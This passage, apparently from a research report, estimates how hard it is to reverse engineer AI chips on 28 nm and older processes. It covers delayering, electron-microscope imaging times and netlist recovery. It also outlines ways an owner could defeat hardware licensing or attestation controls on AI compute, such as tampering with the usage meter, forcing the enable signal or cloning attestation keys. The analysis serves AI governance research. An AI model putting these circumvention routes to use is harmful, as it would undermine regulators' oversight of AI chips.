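# Reverse engineering AI chips built on mature process nodes

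## Mature-node AI chips and the licensing or attestation circuits in them

Reverse engineering a chip means recovering its design from the finished product. The analyst opens the package, photographs the circuit layer by layer, and uses the pictures to work out which components are there, how they connect and what they do together. Chip firms use the technique to study competitors and find infringed patents, and security laboratories use it to look for weaknesses. It now also matters for AI policy, because some researchers have proposed enforcing rules about AI with circuits inside the chips that run it. Such circuits could disable a chip that has no valid authorisation (licensing) or sign statements about the chip's identity, firmware or state for an outside party to check (attestation). The chip's owner can examine these circuits under a microscope, which raises the question of how long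 their design would stay unknown to the owner.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip designers have worked mainly to keep a user's secrets from outsiders, whereas a mechanism that monitors or restricts what a chip does has to withstand attacks by the user. That user has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time. The difficulty of reverse engineering the circuit then depends heavily on how small its features are, and chips made on older processes, at 28 nm and above, are the easiest to begin analyzing.

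### What is inside the package

A chip comes in a package, a flat block with solder balls or pins underneath, which protects the silicon and carries its signals to the circuit board. The package contains the die, a thin rectangle of silicon with transistors at its surface. A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can pass between two others. The manufacturer builds a stack of metal wiring layers above the transistors, separated by insulator. A processor of the 28 nm generation often has around ten of these layers. The lowest wires are the thinnest and connect nearby transistors, while the top ones are thick and mostly carry power and clock signals across the die. Short vertical metal plugs called vias connect each layer to the next.

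Designers describe a large digital chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language rather than drawing each transistor. Software translates the description into standard cells, each a ready-made layout for one logic gate or one single-bit storage element. A library has hundreds of these layouts, and a large chip repeats them millions of times in rows. Other software routes the wires between them. The full list of cells and connections, called the netlist, contains all of the circuit's logic but none of the names, comments or block boundaries that the designers worked with.

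Static memory (SRAM) fills large areas of the chip with a grid of identical tiny cells, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Read-only memory can hold its bits in the layout itself, so every copy of the chip carries the same bits. The manufacturer can also blow fuses on each chip after fabrication, a common way to give it its own serial number or key. Taking one chip apart can therefore reveal what all copies share, but an analyst has to extract chip-specific values from each chip separately.

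A "mature node" here is a manufacturing process generation of 28 nm or above, where the transistors are still flat. Node numbers once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, but that link loosened long ago, and the tightest wires on a 28 nm chip sit about 90 nm apart, centre to centre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract, began volume production at 28 nm in 2011. Transistors of that generation are planar: current runs through a flat strip of silicon with the gate on top. In later generations, starting at 22 nm for Intel and 16 nm for TSMC, the strip stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps over three sides of it. Fins give the gate better control over leakage, but they also leave the analyst with smaller, more crowded features and a bottom layer that is no longer flat.

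### AI chips on old processes

Mature-node AI chips exist outside university laboratories, though the commercial evidence for them is limited. The leading data-centre chips moved to nodes smaller than 28 nm years ago.

The clearest case is the HTX301 from Skymizer, a Taiwanese company. According to *28奈米也能跑兆級大模型 Skymizer發表AI推論晶片攻企業端私有AI商機*, a Chinese-language udn news report on the launch, the chip uses TSMC's 28 nm process, has eight cores and eight standard memory chips, and comes in an ordinary ball-grid package. Engineering samples had been fabricated and were being validated, according to the same report. In its April announcement, Skymizer (2026) claimed that one plug-in card with six of these chips and 384 GB of memory could run a model of 700 billion parameters on about 240 watts. By the launch, Skymizer planned for the first cards to have four chips and 256 GB, enough to run a model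 of about 500 billion parameters.

These are a vendor's figures, and the public demonstrations lag well behind them. In a November release with the server maker MiTAC, Skymizer (2026) announced a showcase of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on an eight-card server, but said the memory allocation and supported workloads were still subject to engineering validation. In June it had shown a model with 30 billion parameters running. The speed hardly matters for reverse engineering, since the silicon exists whatever its speed. The die area would matter more, because it determines how much there is to photograph, but neither the April announcement nor udn's report gives it.

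*ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked Outlier-Free Large-Language-Model Accelerator* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research chip for language models that was fabricated at 55 nm and measured. Four small dies of ReRAM, a memory that keeps its contents without power, sit face to face with one logic die and connect to it through 2,048 metal bumps. A system of four such chips produced 17.82 tokens (word fragments) per second from the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B, but that figure comes from a comparison that adds an external memory interface to every design. The paper compares the chip with others, including CELLA, a 28 nm accelerator from 2025. Other designs exist only as layouts. *Hybrid Systolic Array Accelerator with Optimized Dataflow* (2025), for example, reports simulations of a circuit laid out for TSMC's 28 nm process, so there is no physical chip to take apart.

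The main reason to build an AI chip on a fifteen-year-old process is that memory, rather than arithmetic, limits how fast a language model generates text. For each new token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's active weights from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one. A model with seven billion parameters at four bits each takes up 3.5 GB, so a memory that delivers 50 GB per second caps a single stream of text at about 14 tokens per second, however fast the processor. At two operations per weight, those 14 tokens require about 0.2 trillion operations per second, and the 55 nm chip of Dong and colleagues peaks at 2.33 trillion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the whole field, concludes that memory is the decisive constraint on these chips. Skymizer made the same argument for an earlier design, which could also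 use TSMC's 28 nm process, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Old nodes are cheap, too, and udn adds that the HTX301 needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling.

This argument covers only text generation. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, and Skymizer proposes leaving that phase to ordinary graphics processors. Training a large model takes even more, and the governance proposals mainly concern training at the frontier. So the AI chips that exist at mature nodes are mostly not the ones a regulator would most want to license. *Skymizer partners with Egis to develop 12nm and 6nm AI accelerators* (Liu, 2026) also reports that the company's next chip will use TSMC's 12 nm FinFET process.

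Mature nodes could also matter for AI chips made on newer ones, because governance circuitry need not sit on the same die as the arithmetic. In one proposal, discussed again below, a separate processor guards the AI chip. The proposal does not specify a process node for it, but the job is undemanding, so a small controller may not need the newest process. If so, the effort needed to reverse engineer a 28 nm chip could be relevant to rules for AI chips made at 4 nm.

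### How a chip would check a licence

The most detailed public design for licensing is in James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Others had already suggested Offline Licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has a current digital licence from a regulator. Petrie worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could ship quickly.

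The licence is a small file that lists the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and its own serial number. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about eleven and a half days of running at one gigahertz. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the file is unaltered, but cannot produce a signature.

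When the chip starts up, or uses up its previous allowance, it looks for a licence in its local memory and runs four checks:

- the device identity in the licence must match the chip's own;
- the licence's serial number must be higher than that of any licence used before;
- the allowance must be a sensible number, so not a negative one, for instance;
- the signature must verify against the regulator's public key.

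If any check fails, the chip does no computing and reports that it has no licence. If all four pass, it records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with the clock, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence. In the basic version, the chip loses any remaining allowance when it is switched off.

Petrie's design is largely firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads as it starts. The comparisons are instructions in the firmware, and the regulator's public key is a value in the firmware file. Petrie chose this approach because it would be quick to deploy, since an update could reach chips already sold. The silicon only has to confirm that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and provide memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to hold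 the device identity and the record of used licences. Petrie relies on a ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only go up, to block older firmware. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for the record and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, in which case each licence would have to last a long time. If no such memory is free, the chip could instead send the regulator a request containing fresh random data at every start and wait for a signed reply.

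An analyst who recovered every gate of such a chip would have the circuits the rule relies on but would lack most of the rule, which would be stored in a file.

A hardwired version would expose more of the licensing mechanism to reverse engineering. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such mechanism into licences, meters and throttling actions, and the circuit sketched here is based on their account and Petrie's. An input register would hold the licence, and a signature checker would verify it. The checker would be a sizeable block, since verifying a signature takes arithmetic on very long numbers. The stored public key and device identity would sit next to it, in read-only memory or fuses. The meter would be a counter, which needs 50 bits to hold 10<sup>15</sup>. An enable signal, perhaps a single wire, would let the clock through to the arithmetic units or hold it back. Petrie estimates that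 getting a hardware-based version into new chips would take two to four years, compared with three months for a firmware proof of concept and six months for something sturdier.

### How a chip would vouch for itself

In attestation, by contrast, the chip produces the signature and an outside party checks it. The circuit needs a private key unique to that chip, and the manufacturer keeps the matching public key on record. The circuit also needs a way to measure the firmware, normally by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. A signing engine then uses the private key to sign the measurement and other facts about the chip. The outside party usually sends a random number to include in the signed message, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.

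Petrie uses attestation to support licensing. A signed report could show the regulator that an owner has raised the firmware ratchet and is using up licences rather than hoarding them. O'Gara and colleagues describe using attestation to locate chips. Servers at known places send a challenge, the chip signs it, and the delay before its reply gives a rough limit on the chip's distance. The scheme fails if the owner can read the private key and copy it to a second chip elsewhere.

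Licensing and attestation circuits need different protection for their stored keys. A licensing circuit holds only the regulator's public key, which cannot be used to sign licences, so the danger is that the owner could replace it. An attestation circuit holds a private key, and anyone who reads it can impersonate the chip. Because this key is different on every chip, it is not part of the shared design, and a netlist would show where it is stored but not its value.

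### What is in use and what is on paper

Many of the components these circuits need are already in commercial products. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's documentation for the H100, a widely used data-centre AI chip, which lists firmware authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. He infers from this that the H100 has the hardware features his design depends on, but the documentation does not show how much protected memory is free for a record of licences. In 2021, NVIDIA also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors, an example of a manufacturer throttling its customers' hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions of chips they already have, as a licensing system in commercial use. Confidential computing encrypts data during processing and lets a user verify some facts about the device. It was in use on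 graphics processors by the time of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), but did not yet cover work spread over several processors.

In 2024, Petrie thought that existing AI chips could support licensing by a regulator within a year. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, still called research on AI licensing hardware nascent, and they listed many unsolved problems with their own scheme for locating chips. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that many of the tools they survey are hypothetical and speculative.

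The flexible guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose have also not been built. They would put the AI chip and a separate guarantee processor in one tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor everything that goes in or out and could enforce any rules the parties had agreed on. Trying to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys. Unusually, they want the whole design published so that rival states can each verify that it contains nothing hidden. An owner would therefore know the circuit from the start, and any protection would have to come from the keys and the enclosure.

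Neither the announcements about the HTX301 nor the paper on the 55 nm chip describes a regulator's licence check. Mature-node AI chips and governance circuitry so far exist only separately, so any estimate of how long the design of a chip combining them would stay unknown has to come from work on other chips.

### Four achievements under one name

People use "reverse engineering" for several results that take different skills and very different amounts of work.

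Imaging the chip yields aligned pictures of every layer, in which a person can follow a wire across the die without knowing what it carries. Recovering the netlist turns the pictures into a list of gates, storage elements and connections that a computer can simulate. Understanding a function means identifying, for example, which 50 storage elements, out of perhaps millions, form the usage meter, and which wire stops the clock when they reach zero. Defeating the mechanism means making the chip run without a licence or sign a false statement.

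The last of these neither requires the other three nor follows from them. An analyst may understand a licence check completely and still be unable to forge a licence, because the regulator's private key was never on the chip. The analyst would still have to tamper with the meter, cut or force the enable signal, or get modified firmware accepted, and do it on more than one specimen. Petrie cares most about attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and expects delicate physical work to be hard to repeat at that scale. Several of the attacks on his list need no knowledge of the circuit. An attacker could use a leaked signing key, or exploit a flaw in an old but properly signed version of the firmware on a chip whose owner never raised the ratchet.

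So learning a design could take more or less time than breaking the rule. How long the design stays unknown depends on imaging, netlist recovery and understanding, but an owner interested only in the licence check may need only part of each. Most of the area in most AI chips is memory and arithmetic units, which consist of a few repeated structures, and a counter with one output wire would take up very little of the rest.

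## Removing the layers and imaging the chip

Such a usage meter would sit in the transistor layer, underneath all the metal wiring. An analyst reaches it by destroying the chip from the top down, photographing each layer before removing it. How soon the rest of the analysis can start depends largely on how long this takes. Imaging takes up most of the time in reverse engineering a chip, according to *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* (Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2020).

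### Opening the package and sacrificing a die

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them in acids that leave the die unharmed. Torrance and James (2009), who both worked at the commercial chip-teardown firm Chipworks, wrote in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* that this might be the only step that still followed traditional methods. Ceramic packages need heat or mechanical work instead, and an analyst can mill away a metal lid shared by several dies. The HTX301's ordinary ball-grid package should therefore be easy to remove. The 55 nm research chip of Dong and colleagues would be harder to work on because its memory dies cover the logic die's wiring.

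With an unfamiliar chip, the next step is often to sacrifice one die by cutting down through all its layers and looking at the cut edge. This cross-section shows what each layer is made of and how thick it is, so a technician can choose a removal method for each one. Torrance and James describe a 65 nm phone chip from Texas Instruments with seven metal layers. Its wiring contained copper, aluminium and two metal nitrides, and the metal layers were 0.15 to 1.4 µm thick. The insulation included at least six materials, some in films only 47 nm thick.

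Somebody may have already done this for a chip on a common manufacturing process. In *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology*, Dixon-Warren describes a structural analysis of a 28 nm TSMC chip that came out in July 2011. So at least one commercial laboratory has known the materials in a version of the HTX301's process for about fifteen years.

### Taking off one layer at a time

Delayering methods differ in how well they distinguish between materials and how large an area they can cover evenly.

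Wet etching uses a liquid that dissolves one material much faster than its neighbours. For example, it can remove copper and stop at the thin barrier film around it. But most such liquids etch sideways as fast as downwards, so they can undercut features the analyst wanted to keep. Dry etching uses reactive gas or plasma in a vacuum chamber, which gives finer control.

Ion milling fires energetic ions at the surface to knock atoms off. It works on nearly any material, but metal and insulator wear away at different rates, so a flat surface can end up ridged. Focused ion beams are also slow over large areas. Polishing with an abrasive, often aided by chemicals, can cover a whole die, but it tends to round the edges and smear soft copper.

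Laboratories combine these methods, and Torrance and James estimated that a modern one would have over a hundred recipes for different processes and materials. Faster methods tend to leave a rougher finish. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated chip inspection, describes thinning a die from the back by milling, which is fast but leaves scratches, and then polishing, which is much slower. Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, removed most of the material with very short laser pulses and used an ion beam only for the final polish. They say the laser is orders of magnitude faster than an ion beam alone. Their two-page report shows clean examples on a test chip but gives no timings for a full die.

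### Flatness, and knowing when to stop

The lower metal layers of a modern chip are roughly 150 nm thick. If the polished surface of a 100 mm² die, which is 10 mm across, tilts by 150 nm from one edge to the other, one edge is a full layer deeper and a photograph of the surface shows two layers at once. That is a slope of 15 parts per million. An 800 mm² die is about 28 mm across, so a slope just over a third as steep produces the same 150 nm difference.

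The die may also be uneven before any material is removed. Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* that uneven thickness can return at any stage of delayering, and that the operator has to correct it each time. They propose measuring the remaining silicon from electron-beam images, using image processing and simulation, and adjusting the next removal step to match.

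Stopping at the right depth matters as much as keeping the surface flat. If the operator stops too early, residue from the layer above covers the wires, but going too far removes them permanently. Some laboratories check progress under an electron microscope between short removal steps. Others use an optical microscope, since a thin transparent film changes colour with its thickness, as oil does on water. During ion milling, operators can also monitor the ultraviolet light that the surface emits, which changes with the material.

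### How many chips the work consumes

Removing a layer is irreversible, so analysts want more than one die. Torrance and James describe preparing a separate die for each metal layer and another for the transistor gates. A chip with eleven metal layers therefore requires twelve dies, plus one for the cross-section and some spares. A laboratory can also use a single die, photographing each layer before removing it, but then a mistake at one layer means losing all the layers beneath it.

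Asadi (2021), in *Trojan Scanner*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Florida, estimates that full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples of a chip. The slides do not break the figure down, and it appears in a comparison with a quicker inspection method that needs only one sample, so it may be too high. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 peer-reviewed publications on hardware reverse engineering, also say that perfect results take several samples, but they give no number. Needing even 100 samples would hardly deter an owner with thousands of licensed chips, though it would be a bigger obstacle for someone who had smuggled out two.

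### A 45 nm circuit taken apart

*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node Serial Peripheral Interface Module* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public account of this work near the 28 nm generation. The team, from the American research contractor Battelle and the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to check manufactured chips against trusted designs. They had already delayered a 130 nm version of the same kind of circuit, a small block that passes data between chips. The 45 nm chip had eleven metal layers, ten via layers and three more layers at the transistor level.

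The researchers needed different methods at different depths. The top metal layer was uneven from the factory, so they flattened it with a hard abrasive to keep the unevenness from spreading to the layers below. Fine polishing then exposed the copper layers as far as the fifth. Below that, the copper began to smear and bridge neighbouring wires, and the features were approaching the size of the 50 nm polishing particles. A different polishing mixture, which removed copper and insulator at similar rates, reduced the smearing. For most via layers, they dissolved the copper and photographed the empty holes.

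The researchers reached the lowest via layer and the transistors from the back of the die. They etched away the bulk silicon, then milled with ions in steps of about 50 nm. Each step took 10 to 15 minutes, and they imaged the die with an electron microscope after each one. They reconstructed the block's layout from the images of all the layers.

This is good evidence that a capable laboratory can expose every layer it needs at 45 nm, but the region measured only about 500 by 100 µm (0.05 mm²). A 100 mm² die is 2,000 times larger. At the same removal rate, a single 50 nm step across the whole die would take two to three weeks, so ion milling with that instrument suits small targets. The 45 nm chip also had a buried oxide layer beneath its transistors, which stopped the silicon etch before it reached them. TSMC's ordinary 28 nm chips have no such layer, so an analyst would need another way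 to stop the etch in time.

### Photographing with electrons

Analysts once did all the imaging with light. Torrance and James found that optical microscopes were sufficient for chips down to the 0.25 µm generation, but that electron microscopes were necessary from 0.18 µm onwards. The reason is diffraction, which limits the finest detail a light microscope can separate to roughly the wavelength divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light at 500 nm and a good lens in air, with a numerical aperture of 0.95, the limit is about 260 nm. On a 28 nm chip, several of the most closely spaced wires would fit within that distance and blur into a single grey patch, though the thick upper wires would remain visible.

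A scanning electron microscope (SEM) moves a narrow beam of electrons over the surface, pausing at each point to record how many electrons come back. Each point becomes one pixel. The wavelength of the electrons is a small fraction of a nanometre, so diffraction does not limit resolution in practice at this scale. The operator sets the magnification, the number of pixels, the beam voltage (which controls how deep the electrons go) and the dwell time (how long the beam rests on each pixel). A longer dwell time makes the image less noisy but slows the scan.

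Two kinds of electrons come back from the sample, and they need different detectors. Secondary electrons are slow electrons that the beam knocks out of the top few nanometres, so they show the shape of the surface. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that bounce off atoms somewhat deeper down. Heavier atoms scatter more of them back, so copper appears bright against the insulator. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers prefer backscattered electrons for imaging metal layers and secondary electrons for transistor gates.

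Dick James, the co-author of the 2009 paper, later described the trade-off in an article for TechInsights, a chip-analysis company. Backscattered images are easier for software to interpret and less sensitive to debris from delayering, but they need a stronger beam and a longer dwell time, so they take longer to capture and resolve less detail. They can also show unwanted structures from below the layer being imaged. On the 45 nm chip, tungsten plugs under the first metal layer showed through and interfered with the image of the vias that Patel and colleagues wanted.

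### How small the pixels have to be

James's rule is that every feature should be at least 5 to 10 pixels wide. In a recent Samsung phone processor, the lower wires repeat every 36 nm with 6 nm gaps between them, so he concludes that the pixels can be no larger than 1 nm.

The features on a 28 nm chip are much larger. Semiconductor Digest published measurements of a Kintex-7, a programmable chip that TSMC made at 28 nm. The wires in its four lowest metal layers repeat about every 96 nm. If wire and gap are equally wide, each is 48 nm, and the rule gives pixels of 4.8 to 9.6 nm. The shortest transistor gates measured about 33 nm, which gives pixels of 3.3 to 6.6 nm. TechInsights' *Logic Blog* reports gates as short as 27 nm in another version of the process, which gives pixels of 2.7 to 5.4 nm.

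A 5 nm pixel falls within all three ranges, with nearly ten pixels across a wire and five to seven across a gate. An analyst who needs to image only the wires could try 10 nm, slightly outside the rule, and scan four times as fast.

### How long the photographs take

The scanning time follows from the number of pixels:

time = area ÷ (pixel size² × pixel rate) × number of image sets

An image set is one complete pass over the die. A chip needs more image sets than it has metal layers, because the vias must be photographed too. TechInsights takes two sets of the same region, one to highlight the wires and one to highlight the vias. A chip with ten metal layers, nine via layers between them and a few transistor-level layers needs a little over 20 image sets. The 28 nm chips that Dixon-Warren discusses had eleven or twelve metal layers.

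At 5 nm per pixel, one square millimetre contains 200,000 × 200,000 pixels, or 40 billion. A single-beam microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would image that area in 4,000 seconds, so 20 image sets would take about 22 hours. At the same rate, a 100 mm² die would take 93 days. An 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest that standard lithography machines can print in one exposure, would take two years.

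The pixel rate is the weakest of these assumptions. Asadi's slides include a table of scanning times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. The fastest setting rests for one microsecond on each pixel, which allows at most a million pixels a second, a tenth of the assumed rate. Wilson and colleagues used ten microseconds for their images of a smart-card chip. The totals change in proportion:

| Pixel rate | 1 mm² | 100 mm² | 800 mm² |
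|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million a second (assumed) | 22 hours | 93 days | 2 years |
| 1 million a second (Asadi, fastest setting) | 9 days | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 a second (Wilson and colleagues) | 93 days | 25 years | 203 years |

According to the formula, one pass over the small chip in Asadi's table should take 6.6 hours at the fastest setting and the finest pixel size, about 10 nm. The table lists 9 hours 22 minutes, so real scans take about 40% longer than the dwell time alone implies, perhaps because the microscope also has to move the sample and start each new frame. At 100 microseconds a pixel, the same pass takes almost 31 days. Wilson and colleagues also mention scans of over 30 days, but both figures come from the same Florida group and probably have the same origin.

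It is hard to tell from published numbers which row applies to a well-equipped firm. Torrance and James wrote in 2009 that their staff could set up a scan in the evening and find the whole layer imaged in the morning. In twelve hours, a microscope running at 10 million pixels a second covers about 170 mm² with 20 nm pixels, a plausible size for a chip of that time, but only 11 mm² with 5 nm pixels. At 1 million pixels a second, it would cover only 17 mm² with 20 nm pixels. Their remark therefore suggests speeds well above those in the Florida table, although some of the overnight scans may have been done with an optical microscope.

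The scan rate is limited because faster scanning puts fewer electrons on each pixel, which makes the image noisier. A beam current of one nanoampere delivers about 6.2 billion electrons a second. At 10 million pixels a second, each pixel receives about 620 electrons, and that number varies randomly by about 4%. The actual noise is worse because the detector catches only some of the electrons that come back. Bright copper is still distinguishable from dark insulator in a fairly noisy image, but fainter contrasts need slower scans. A higher beam current reduces the noise but makes the beam harder to focus to a fine point.

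### Ways to shorten the scan

The easiest way to reduce imaging time is to use larger pixels for layers with larger wires. On the 45 nm chip, the smallest features measured 100 to 144 nm in the fifth to eighth metal layers and 800 nm in the two layers above them. By James's rule, 20 nm pixels would be small enough for all six layers, and a scan at that size needs a sixteenth as many pixels as one at 5 nm. If ten of the twenty image sets on a 28 nm chip could use 20 nm pixels, imaging a 100 mm² die would take about 49 days instead of 93.

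Imaging time falls almost in proportion to the number of microscopes, provided there are enough prepared samples to keep them busy. Preparing a separate sample for each layer lets several microscopes scan different layers at once, whereas a single die stripped layer by layer can be in only one microscope at a time. At the assumed rate, ten microscopes would finish the 800 mm² die in 74 days.

Multi-beam microscopes scan with many beams in parallel. *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes them as significantly faster than standard models, but scarce and several times as expensive. An instrument with 60 beams, each running at 10 million pixels a second, would need about a day and a half to image the 100 mm² die and twelve days for the 800 mm² one. At a million pixels a second per beam, those times would be 15 days and four months.

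Botero and colleagues also write that such tools could produce petabytes of data in a day. At one byte per pixel, even one petabyte a day would take more than a thousand beams, each imaging 10 million pixels a second, so their figure looks like a loose upper bound. The data volume is still a burden, because the twenty image sets of a 100 mm² die come to 80 terabytes at one byte per pixel, not counting the overlaps that software needs to join neighbouring images.

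X-ray imaging could avoid some of the delayering. Botero and colleagues note that X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many angles, can speed up imaging of a chip's upper metal layers. But the X-ray methods that resolve the finest wires need a lot of time on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays.

An analyst who wants only the licence check can save time by imaging just part of the die in fine detail. At the assumed rate, imaging one layer of an 800 mm² die with 50 nm pixels takes nine hours and shows enough to distinguish the regular grids of memory and arithmetic from the irregular logic between them. If the relevant logic fits in 5 mm², twenty fine image sets of that area take less than five days, or about 46 days at a million pixels a second. However, an important wire may leave the chosen area, and the analyst may need to follow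 it across the die. If the laboratory has already polished away the layer containing that wire, it will have to prepare another specimen.

### What changes with the node

Halving the pixel size quadruples the imaging time, so newer chips, which need smaller pixels, take much longer to image. With the 1 nm pixels in James's example, a 100 mm² die has 25 times as many pixels per layer as with 5 nm pixels. Imaging it with the same microscope and number of image sets would take more than six years instead of 93 days.

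That comparison is for equal areas of silicon, but a newer process fits the same circuit into a smaller area. If pixels shrink in proportion to the features, a given licensing circuit takes roughly as many pixels at 5 nm as at 28 nm. For a small target, the advantage of a mature node is therefore more in the physical preparation. The layers are thicker, which leaves more room for error in keeping the surface flat and stopping at the right depth, and the transistors are planar. The images can also be aligned less precisely. TechInsights needs neighbouring images to line up to within 3 pixels, which is 3 nm in James's example and would be 15 nm on a 28 nm chip imaged with 5 nm pixels.

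Published research follows the same pattern. Excluding some older studies above 500 nm, Karadağ and colleagues found 40 publications on taking chips apart that stated the node. Most covered flat transistors between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered fin-shaped transistors, at 22 nm or below, and none covered the newer type in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. Another 39 publications did not disclose the node. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work in English, so it is weak evidence of what firms and intelligence agencies can do. James's article covers a commercial workflow for chips at 5 nm and smaller nodes.

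## Turning the images into a netlist

Imaging a 100 mm² die with 5 nm pixels produces about 80 terabytes of greyscale images. Analysts once traced the wires by hand on printed photographs, as Karadağ and colleagues recount. That is impractical for a chip with millions of cells, so software now does most of the analysis.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Overlapping image tiles of one layer | One large image of the layer |
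| Aligning | The large images of all layers | A stack in which vias meet the right wires |
| Segmentation | The grey images in the stack | Outlines of wires, vias and transistor parts |
| Cell recognition | Images or outlines of the transistor level | A list of cells with their types, positions and pins |
| Tracing | Outlines of wires and vias, and the cells' pins | Groups of pins that share a connection |
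| Writing the netlist | The cells and the groups of pins | A file that a computer can simulate |

A mistake in any step carries over into the later ones. For example, if two image tiles are joined badly, the netlist can contain broken or swapped wires.

### Joining tiles and aligning layers

An electron microscope photographs a chip one small tile at a time, and the stage that moves the sample is too imprecise to show exactly where each tile belongs. The operator therefore makes neighbouring tiles overlap, and software slides one across the other until the shared strip matches best. James explains that when the strip contains a repeating pattern, such as the dummy metal that manufacturers use to fill empty areas, several positions match equally well. Comparing a tile with more than one neighbour often identifies the correct position. The software then solves for all the tile positions together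 and discards the matches that disagree most with the rest.

Stitching the images together takes a lot of computing. In 2021, TechInsights reported that stitching 567 tiles, each 16,384 pixels on a side, took 33 hours on an ordinary processor, about 3 hours on a graphics processor and 17 minutes on rented cloud computers. With 5 nm pixels, 567 such tiles cover about 3.8 mm². If the times grow in proportion, stitching twenty image sets of a 100 mm² die would take about two years on the ordinary processor, 66 days on the graphics processor and six days in the cloud. So even one such graphics processor could stitch the images in less time than the 93 days a microscope needs to take them, and newer hardware should be faster.

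To align two layers, software or an analyst picks anchor points visible in both and warps one image to fit the other. The wires and gaps at the bottom of a 28 nm chip are each 48 nm wide, so a via misaligned by 48 nm appears to land in a gap. A via misaligned by 96 nm appears to land on the neighbouring wire and connects the wrong circuits in the netlist. An error of 96 nm is about ten parts per million of the width of a 10 mm die, so matching the corners of two layers is not enough.

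### Marking the wires and vias

Segmentation extracts the shapes of wires and vias from a greyscale image of a metal layer. In a perfect image, insulator would be black, wires grey and vias white, and two brightness thresholds would separate them. Real images are noisy and unevenly lit, so the shades overlap. According to James, a person can tune the thresholds for a couple of pictures but not for thousands.

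Vias are harder to label because they cover so few pixels that a program could mark everything as "not a via" and be right almost everywhere. TechInsights got better results from neural networks, and balanced their training by leaving out image patches without vias. It then used filters to remove small false bridges and close small gaps. The output is a set of polygons in GDSII, the file format chip designers use to send layouts to a factory.

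### Recognising the cells

There are two main ways to identify the standard cells. Template matching compares the image with a library of reference pictures, one for each cell layout, and records a cell wherever the similarity is high enough. Cells sit in rows along the power lines and can face only a few ways, which makes the search easier. Software has to look for large cells first, since the pattern of a small cell can also occur inside a larger one.

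Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, used template matching on a 45 nm system-on-chip of about 97 mm². Acid stripped away everything above the doped silicon of the transistors, and this preparation took less than 40 minutes. A microscope then photographed the entire layer overnight, taking about 4,500 images in 8.5 hours. Each pixel was about 65 nm wide, so each cell was only 29 pixels high, which was enough to tell many cell shapes apart. Courbon tested the recognition software on 0.4% of the chip and tuned it to avoid false matches, even if it missed some cells. The software had trouble distinguishing cells that differed only slightly, for example by an extra reset input.

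That single layer contains neither the transistor gates nor the wires, so it is not enough to reconstruct a netlist, but it can show which areas to examine. For example, thirty-two identical storage cells side by side suggest a 32-bit register or counter, and a usage meter might be recognizable in the same way.

Transistor-level recognition identifies a cell by its circuit rather than its overall appearance. Software finds the transistors and the connections between them, then compares that arrangement with known gates. A two-input NAND gate, for instance, has two transistors in series on the ground side and two in parallel on the supply side, whatever its shape. *Fast and Robust Topology-Based Logic Gate Identification for Automated IC Reverse Engineering* (Durà, Pallarès and colleagues, 2017) reduces each arrangement to a compact signature. They report that the signature depends very little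 on the process generation, the transistor sizes or the accuracy of the recovered layout. Their tool, Gate-X, uses it to identify gates automatically.

Template matching suits a chip with a known cell library and consistent images, and it can work with coarse pixels. Transistor-level recognition needs clear images of the gates, doped regions, contacts and lowest wires, but it works on unfamiliar or custom-made cells. An analyst can combine the two methods by working out each new cell layout once at transistor level, then using template matching to find the copies.

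If the analyst has no library, software can build one by searching for repeated patterns. Zhu, Wilson and colleagues report detection rates of 100% and 92.78% in *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*. Their test material included a circuit for the AES cipher. Courbon notes that designers reuse standard cells across many products, so a library recovered from one 28 nm chip could help with the next.

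### Why repetition helps

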